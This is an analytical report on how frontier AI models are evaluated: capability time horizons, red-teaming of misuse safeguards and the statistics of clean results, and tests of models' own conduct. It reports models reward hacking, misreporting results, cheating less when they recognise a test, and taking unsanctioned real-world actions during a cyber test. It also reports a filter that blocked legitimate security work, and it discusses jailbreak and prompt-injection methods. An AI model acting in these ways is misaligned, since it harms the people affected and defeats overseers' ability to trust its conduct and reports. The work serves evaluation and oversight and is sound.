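### How long a task can a model finish?

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 60% on one may require more ability than 90% on another. METR avoids this by expressing a model's ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can run by itself, and when a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

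METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon is much shorter if the model must succeed more reliably. With *b* equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

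From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, a rate that METR (2026) confirmed in January with a larger set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. On METR's new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. On its coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

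METR needed the new tasks because its old set had too few long ones. Only 31 of the 228 old tasks took people eight hours or more. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. By May, METR was warning that the old tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

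Adding longer tasks is difficult because people have to do them too. METR calculates a task's length from the times of people who succeeded, and uses experts' estimates for some tasks where it lacks reliable times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data. Counting the people who failed raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In its March note, METR suggested that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%.

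The doubling time is more robust than the horizon. It moved by less than 10% in each version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, since an error that affects every model in the same way doesn't change the trend. This helps forecasters more than it helps a developer who has to decide whether a model has crossed a 20-hour threshold, because that decision depends on the horizon itself.

Doublings of a model's time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

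Much of the work that matters has no answer a program can check, and better statistics won't fix that. METR's update therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

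When a tester's own tasks can no longer settle how capable a model is, the tester has to rely more on evidence from the developer. METR had this problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. In September, it judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

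### Test results and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the time-horizon charts are badly misleading. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

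Those ratios are not very solid, because Naam derived the benchmark side from a general index of AI capability rather than from METR's direct measurements of each model. He acknowledges objections to the index and to the treatment of tasks that may have been impossible. But the direction of the gap is credible. OpenAI reported in November that its models did less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's older tasks, which are easier to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's own capability index.

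Models do best where success is easy to check, as in breaking into a computer, where the attack either works or it doesn't. Benchmarks may therefore overstate the danger much less in cybersecurity than in laboratory work, so it would be a mistake to discount every dangerous capability equally. The gaps between fields are already large. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software work. A 27-hour horizon in software is almost no evidence of what a model could help someone do at a laboratory bench.

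### The capability results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its release report for Astra, the model it rated Critical for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. The report shows what happens when a model scores high on capability tests.

OpenAI drew on both benchmark scores and expert-led assessments for Astra's launch. Astra solved 88.0% of the reverse-engineering tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, it solved 42.4%, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

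A model that scores 42.4% can still receive the highest danger rating because OpenAI's threshold concerns whether the model *can* find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a model that succeeds most of the time. Doubts about elicitation matter much less here than in the hospital example, because better prompts or tools could only have raised the scores.

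These results rule out the claim that the model is unable to cause harm in cybersecurity. They also do not support the other two safety claims, about safeguards and conduct, so OpenAI needed separate evidence for those. It strengthened its protections against harmful actions by users and by the model itself. Because the rating also applied before release, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved checkpoints and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

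The highest cybersecurity scores came from a version of Astra that lacks the production safeguards and is not available to customers. How much of that ability an outsider can use depends on how well the safeguards withstand a deliberate attack.

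## Red-team tests of safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to show that people who want to misuse that ability can't access it. Ordinary use is poor evidence for this because most users never try to misuse it. Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and search for ways past the safeguards. A jailbreak is a method that gets past them. The most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, works on many different dangerous requests without having to be redesigned for each one.

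A developer could not support a claim that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. In Astra's release report, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and costly to find. The claim therefore has to specify an attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a lone novice with less than $30,000. Safeguards that stop this person may not stop a criminal group.

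The safeguards also have to leave the model usable, since a filter that blocked every request would withstand any attack. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether Astra refused harmful requests and allowed harmless ones. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Answers to the 17.1% of harmful requests it did not refuse can differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

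### Expert teams, automated attacks and bounties

Expert teams imitate a skilled attacker most closely, because they study the system and change their approach when something fails. Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards before its release. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The extra access makes that result more reassuring, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the teams spent.

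According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all affect what the team finds. Testers often miss faults, especially when they have little access or few resources.

Experts also test what a model can do, which is different from red-teaming its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biology specialists who tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice.

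Programs can try far more attacks than people can. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), counting only the computing used to run Astra, not the attacking programs. The attackers had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, so OpenAI added protections and kept testing them.

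OpenAI also uses fixed sets of attacks, which make it easy to compare models. On one set about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. This comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's attacker programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to resist one program's style of attack. OpenAI ran this test without the filters that protect the public product, so it measured only one layer of the defence.

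Public bounties pay outsiders for jailbreaks and can attract people a developer would not have thought to hire. Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to the cybersecurity outlet SC Media. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though two jailbreaks worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. In a separate 20-hour test, 10a Labs failed to get an older model with Fable's safeguards to help with ransomware.

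Attempts in the public bounty averaged 36 seconds each, so many must have been very short or automated. The large total is therefore weaker evidence than it appears of how the safeguards would hold up against a patient attacker. People who find a jailbreak may also keep it or sell it elsewhere instead of reporting it. For this reason, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

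### Results with and without safeguards

A red-team result shows how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but not how much an attacker gains by doing so. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test a model with and without its safeguards and report both results.

If a developer reports only that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, readers can't tell whether its answers to the other 2% were useless or as good as a specialist's. Refusals also don't stop a thief who has the weights or a customer who retrains the model.

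If the developer reports only what the model can do without safeguards, readers learn roughly how bad the worst case could be, but not whether the company can safely offer the model through its own products. A reassuring result can also hide weak safeguards. They do no harm on a model that lacks the dangerous ability, so the developer may not discover the weakness until it puts the same safeguards on a more capable model.

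Bowen and colleagues consider four cases, based on whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests. A model that lacks the abilities and reliably refuses is probably safe to release, even with open weights (which anyone can download). If it lacks the abilities but often complies, release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model. A dangerous model that reliably refuses may be safe to offer through the developer's own products, as long as the developer protects the weights and limits retraining by customers. A dangerous model that often complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

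Researchers ran an illustrative test on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then measured how often each model complied with 39 openly dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct chemistry answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
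|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Both the ability and compliance columns are needed to see which precautions mattered most for each model. GPT-4o and o1 were about equally capable, but o1 complied about as rarely as the two models that knew less chemistry. GPT-4o therefore needed better safeguards, while the priority for o1 was to protect its weights and look for attacks that the tests had missed.

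The example is better evidence for reporting both results than for a verdict on any of these models. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the paper, Bowen and colleagues call their danger thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary. With 39 requests, a measured compliance rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 27%, so even the three better models might exceed the 20% threshold. This is too little evidence for their suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe with open weights.

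When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports in early 2025, they found few with both kinds of result:

- OpenAI gave both for o1, with details of its methods.
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without explaining how often they still refused, and gave no results with safeguards.
- Google gave only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5 and no specific refusal rates, although customers could retrain the model on any data they liked.
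- Meta published one sentence about chemical, biological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, which did not make clear which version it had tested.
- DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model, and Alibaba reported only a brief one, with safeguards, for Qwen-2.

Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because developers gave them nothing else.

Some developers now report tests of their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported in November 2025 that external biology and cybersecurity testers had worked on GPT-5 under both conditions. The June 2026 release report for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also makes this comparison. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better at developing cyberattacks than the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters detect cybersecurity requests and send them to Opus 4.8. The difference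 in performance between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the capability an attacker would gain by getting past the filters.

If a developer can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that model's safety case may not need refusal tests. Bowen and colleagues still want developers to run these tests to guide preparations for later models. This matters more when each release is more capable than the last. They also acknowledge that a version without safeguards is a security risk, so the developer must strictly limit access to it.

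### What a clean result can establish

Suppose testers make *n* attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is approximately

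*p* = 3/*n*

A safeguard with no failures in 300 trials has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If people made a million requests like those tested each day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day at that volume would take three million trials without a failure.

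Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to public safety benchmarks. If a model shows no failures on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 174. For the largest set Kaur examined, which had 2,100 prompts, the limit is about one in 700. Sets of this size can reveal common failures but can't rule out rare ones, which matter most if a single failure could contribute to a catastrophe.

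Like repeated runs of one task, the prompts often aren't independent, because benchmarks tend to contain many variations on a few templates. If the 300 prompts came in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only about as much information as 158 independent prompts. The limit would then rise from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

The assumption fails more badly with a real attacker, who uses each refusal to choose the next attempt and needs to succeed only once. Even an attacker who learned nothing, with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, would have a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts.

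Successful attacks also come in clusters, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it and share it with others. The safeguards might hold for weeks and then fail almost every time for everyone who knows the method, so an average failure rate would not describe either period.

The same problem affects how testers count their attempts. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit on the success rate of 95% after one failed campaign and 53% after four. If each of the four organisations that attacked Astra ran one independent campaign, their failures wouldn't rule out a 50% chance that a fifth team of similar skill would succeed.

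An expert campaign can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if it usually defeats weak safeguards and rarely defeats strong ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would defeat weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguards are strong increase by a factor of nine. If the team would also defeat strong safeguards 85% of the time, its failure increases those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

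Those rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones. It could start by having the same team attack a system with a known weakness and recording how often the team finds it. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

### Expert effort as a measure

The time a skilled person needs to break through a safeguard is a better measure of its strength against attackers than a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one and more than seven hours on the other, about 40 times as long.

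The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. General ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks. The institute thinks the effort developers put into their defences matters much more.

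A fortyfold increase is a large improvement, but it comes from comparing just two systems, and another expert might have needed two hours or 20. Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, so the seven hours needed in biology don't show how long a model's cybersecurity safeguards would last.

Whether seven hours is enough depends on the attacker. Clymer and colleagues define a serious attempt at misuse as one that takes a novice more than two weeks, and seven more hours would hardly discourage someone willing to spend that long. But the institute's figure is for experts, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

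Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn such times into an estimate of risk. Specialists write a representative set of dangerous requests, and each member of a red team tries to get them answered. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, and plots the grades against the hours spent. If the product bans suspicious accounts, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results.

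The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up before getting the help they need. It compares the remaining risk with the risk if it had never released the model. The result is conservative only if the testers are on average more skilled than the attackers, have similar resources and have good reason to try hard. Testers who are paid a fixed fee and gain nothing from finding a flaw may not try hard, which could make weak safeguards look strong.

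Unlike a list of failed attacks, this method gives the developer a risk estimate to compare with its limit. The weakest input is the estimate of how long attackers would persist, because it depends largely on specialists' judgement. The developer also has to extend the curve beyond the hours it tested. Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team continue after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. The developer would forecast the risk at least a month ahead and act before the estimate passed its limit.

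### What a red-team result must state

A claim that testers found no jailbreaks is useful evidence only if it comes with a description of the test. The table lists the details readers need, along with what OpenAI reported about the four organisations that attacked Astra.

| Detail | Why it matters | Reported for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | A different model or filter may have different weaknesses. | Astra with safeguards; no exact version |
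| Hours | An afternoon without success is weak evidence. | None given |
| Testers' skill | Inexperienced testers may miss what an attacker would find. | Organisations with experience of attacking OpenAI's models |
| Testers' access | Inside information makes a clean result more convincing. | Feedback on which stage had blocked an attempt |
| Success criterion | A narrow definition can turn failures into passes. | Access to help that OpenAI's policies prohibit, with severity also depending on how much ability the model keeps |
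| Failures found | Lesser failures can reveal a wider weakness. | None that met the criterion |
| Fixes and retests | A fix may not work, or may create a new gap. | A rapid repair process; no details of individual repairs |

Disputes are most likely over what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic released it, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such claims are hard to judge partly because Anthropic set Fable 5 to block some legitimate security work, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network. Someone who gets help with a simple task of this kind has bypassed the filter but may have gained little that is dangerous.

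A developer can reasonably grade jailbreaks by severity, as long as it sets the grades before testing and also reports the less severe ones. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't show how many less severe jailbreaks its testers found.

When a developer changes a filter, the count of clean trials, *n*, strictly speaking returns to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system. OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks against Astra and found no significant loss of protection. This is a sensible way to check that old gaps are still closed, but it can't reveal new ones. To find those, the people who found the original weakness need time to attack the repaired system. If they find the weakness two days before release, the developer may have time to write a fix but not to test it properly.

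## Tests of the model's own conduct

To assess the risk that a model will cheat on a legitimate task or mislead the person who set it, a developer needs evidence of what the model tends to do. Filters and access limits protect against people who want to misuse the model, but they do little about this risk.

*Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause harm or contribute to it. The tester judges whether the model's response made harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. Some test requests are openly harmful, while others are innocent but risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests, so the soundness of the claim depends on the soundness of those tests.

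Some earlier tests in this area measured what models were able to do. Anthropic's *sabotage evaluations* (2024) tested whether models could mislead users or undermine human oversight, for instance by steering someone towards a bad decision. If a model can do this, the developer also needs to know whether it would do so in practice.

Developers now test for several kinds of bad conduct. The table gives four, with findings from Anthropic's September report on Mythos 5.1.

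| Conduct | A typical test | Finding for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Instructions push the model to assert something it knows is false. | It went along more often than recent models when it judged the falsehood to be low-harm. |
| Reward hacking | The model can get credit for a task without doing it. | It falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than earlier models. |
| Sabotage | The model has a chance to work secretly against its users or overseers. | Monitoring of staff use found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception. |
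| Harmful help | Users ask a coding agent for malicious software, among other things. | It refused 90.3% of the time, and helped with permitted requests 98.4% of the time. |

### From a scenario to a score

A developer that wants to know whether its new coding agent cheats when it can't finish a job honestly must first define cheating. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study AI's effects on users, Anthropic recommends stating exactly what counts as a pass or a fail. It also wants testers to count two kinds of failure: harmful responses, and refusals of requests the model should have accepted.

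The developer then writes a scenario in which the agent must make a program run twice as fast, which the developer knows is impossible. The script that measures the speed is in a folder the agent can edit. The agent passes if it reports that it missed the target, and fails if it edits the script or reports a speed the program never reached. The developer must decide beforehand how to score an agent that edits the script and says so. A second version, with an achievable target, shows whether the agent gives up too easily.

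A model's responses vary, so the developer runs each scenario many times. Anthropic ran each of its 61 malicious coding requests ten times to get the 90.3% refusal rate. A model that always complied with six of the requests and never with the others would score about the same as one that complied with every request a tenth of the time. Someone who kept asking could get the second model to help with most of the requests, but the first model with only six. Readers therefore learn more from the results for each scenario than from the average.

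Testers can also run a different test from the one they intended. Gray Swan, a company that attacks Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, discovered that the model had been able to think in some earlier runs labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed.

Many conduct tests are long conversations, so developers automate the tester. In an automated behavioural audit, one language model, the investigator, draws the model under test into a difficult situation, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company used about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions.

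Even an audit of this size can't rule out rare misconduct, for the same reason that a clean red-team result can't. An investigator can find such conduct more easily by steering the model towards situations likely to provoke it, but the resulting rate of misconduct then applies to the audit's scenarios, not to ordinary use.

Anthropic had previously used a version of an older model as investigator and judge, so that no model graded itself. For Mythos Preview, it used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and the scores followed the same trends with either. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview's grading was not biased in its own favour, though two models from the same company could miss the same problems.

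To find such blind spots, people have to grade some of the transcripts themselves. Suppose the coding agent produced 1,000 transcripts and cheated in ten. The automated judge catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs, so it flags nine real cases and about 20 false ones. The apparent cheating rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged transcripts are honest.

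If human graders measure both kinds of error, the developer can correct the score:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The estimated rate of cheating is therefore (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. But the graders also have to read transcripts that the judge didn't flag, to find the cheating it missed. Only one of the roughly 971 unflagged transcripts contains cheating, so a person who read 100 of them would probably find nothing. For rare conduct, checking the judge can take more work than running the test.

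Reading transcripts can also expose problems that a passing grade doesn't show. In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user kept asking Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how someone could construct such a list, which a judge checking only for refusal would have missed.

A reviewer can also mistake cheating for honest work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reading transcripts that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first because Fable 5.2's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences changed what the solution did.

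No one can read all the transcripts a large developer produces. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for tests in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It provides much stronger evidence than the first, though it still depends on the scan and on Claude's judgement.

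### When a model recognises a test

A good score is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. This is harder to assume when the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Models sometimes mention this awareness in their written reasoning, but Anthropic found in its June report on Mythos 5 that they don't always do so.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of conduct tests. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with great autonomy, where a developer most needs reliable results.

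In Anthropic's newer, narrower measure, an investigator uses tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Scores of 6 or more went to 32% of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 29%, which counted any private suspicion of being tested.

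How much a model's awareness of being tested distorts a result depends on which scenarios it recognises as tests and how its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, recognises 43% of test sessions, and misbehaves in 2% of sessions overall. Its rate of misconduct in the sessions it did not recognise as tests would be 2%/0.57, or about 3.5%. But if it recognised 95% of the sessions about shutdown and still misbehaved in 2% of them, the rate in those it did not recognise would be 40%. An average across all scenarios could hide the higher rate in the shutdown sessions.

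cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. In June, Anthropic had described the behavioural effects as only modest for Claude Sonnet 5, even though the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Modest effects in one model are weak grounds for assuming the same of a later and more capable one.

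One easy way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice used a honeypot, a scenario with a planted opportunity to cheat, and added a line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

peralice did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and later replaced a title that had described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid". The experiment shows that an explicit warning changed the model's conduct in one scenario, but not how often the model reaches the same conclusion unaided. There is another reason for suspicion, though. Fable 5.2 cheated hardly at all on most of peralice's honeypots, but it did exploit flaws in an ordinary public coding task. Its low scores may partly reflect an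 ability to tell the two apart.

Testers with access to a model's internals can instead try to suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by inhibiting the internal activity it associated with being tested, and the model's conduct became slightly worse. With Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models. This suggests that ordinary tests made both models look somewhat better behaved than they were. The evidence isn't conclusive, because changing a model's internal activity can have other effects.

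The same kind of inspection can cover training. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview report, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts and looked for internal patterns linked to deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so such methods may become more important.

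Testers also try to make the scenarios more convincing. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued for this in a critique of Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 4. A realistic test would give the model a useful job, the software that real customers use, believable colleagues and folders full of irrelevant files. The tester would check whether the model believed the scenario before drawing any conclusion from its behaviour. OpenAI replays real sessions with its programming assistant, which requires less invented material but can only cover situations that have already come up.

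### When the model is wrong about being in a test

Most worries about evaluation awareness concern a model that behaves better because it thinks it is being tested, but a model can also behave worse if it thinks nothing around it is real. This happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's ability to break into a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the filters were off. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

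In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the test in a simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

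Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning described the scenario as fake. That seems right, because a model that reaches this conclusion in a test could also reach it after release, when the people affected are real. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. If a developer could demonstrate it, a model's awareness of being tested would no longer undermine the test results.

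### Training until the tests pass

Even a model that never recognised a test could pass one for the wrong reason. nostalgebraist's main objection to the Claude 4 report was that Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide further training. A developer that keeps training a model until it passes most of the tests will have a model that passes most of them, however it behaves elsewhere.

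nostalgebraist described two kinds of bad model that could come through this process. One recognises tests and deliberately behaves well in them. The other has learned to behave well in situations like the tests and still misbehaves in others. The report on either model, nostalgebraist argued, might look much like the one Anthropic published.

A passing test result is weaker evidence of safety when a developer tests several snapshots of a model and releases one that passes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a sound model passes a set of tests 95% of the time and a flawed one passes 20% of the time, by luck. If the developer tests only one snapshot, a pass multiplies the odds that it is sound by 4.75. Suppose instead that the developer tests ten snapshots and releases one that passes. If all ten were flawed and their results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.8^10,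 or 89%. If all ten were sound, it would be almost 100%. Finding a snapshot that passes therefore multiplies the odds that the snapshots are sound by only about 1.1.

Real snapshots resemble one another, so choosing among them does less damage than this. Training a model to fix its test failures can do more damage, because the developer no longer relies on chance to produce a snapshot that passes. Anthropic discussed the problem in its April 2026 risk report under the name "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

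Two people who co-wrote the Claude 4 report replied to nostalgebraist. One denied that Anthropic had trained the model against a fixed set of alignment tests in the way the criticism implied. Much of the testing was adaptive, with people and programs generating new scenarios as they went. The same person conceded that adaptive testing has a similar problem, since a developer could still keep adjusting a model until its best testers found nothing.

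The other co-author explained that when training had drawn heavily on one test, the team gave more weight to others. The team had not reserved any tests for the end. The co-author also thought that a deceptive model would very probably have revealed its deception in some earlier snapshot, several of which the team had examined. That argument is reasonable if a model's ability to deceive grows gradually, but weaker if the model learns to recognise tests before it learns to misbehave.

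Both agreed that the assessment fell short of a safety case. Anthropic's argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 relied on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

The most direct remedy is a held-out test, a set of scenarios that nobody uses during training and that the developer runs once, on the version it intends to ship. As nostalgebraist pointed out, if the model fails, the developer will presumably try to fix it, and from then on the test is guiding training too. The developer would then need new scenarios to check the fix, and time to run them.

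Independent methods help for a similar reason. If a model has only learned the right answers to one set of tests, there is no particular reason to expect it to look good in staff use, in readings of its internal activity or in an outside tester's scenarios. This protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps those results out of training. One co-author suggested that a future safety case might let neutral experts read tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal examples and small tests.

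Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, show how much results can depend on the test method. Gray Swan tried a fixed collection of attacks on Fable 5.1, and 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. It also used a program that had learned to attack a set of 40 coding scenarios by practising on earlier Claude models. Without the extra protections that Anthropic adds to its products, that program succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the scenarios differed, but a developer that used only the fixed collection would have been far too confident in the model's resistance to prompt injection.

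### The alignment assessment for Claude Fable 5.2

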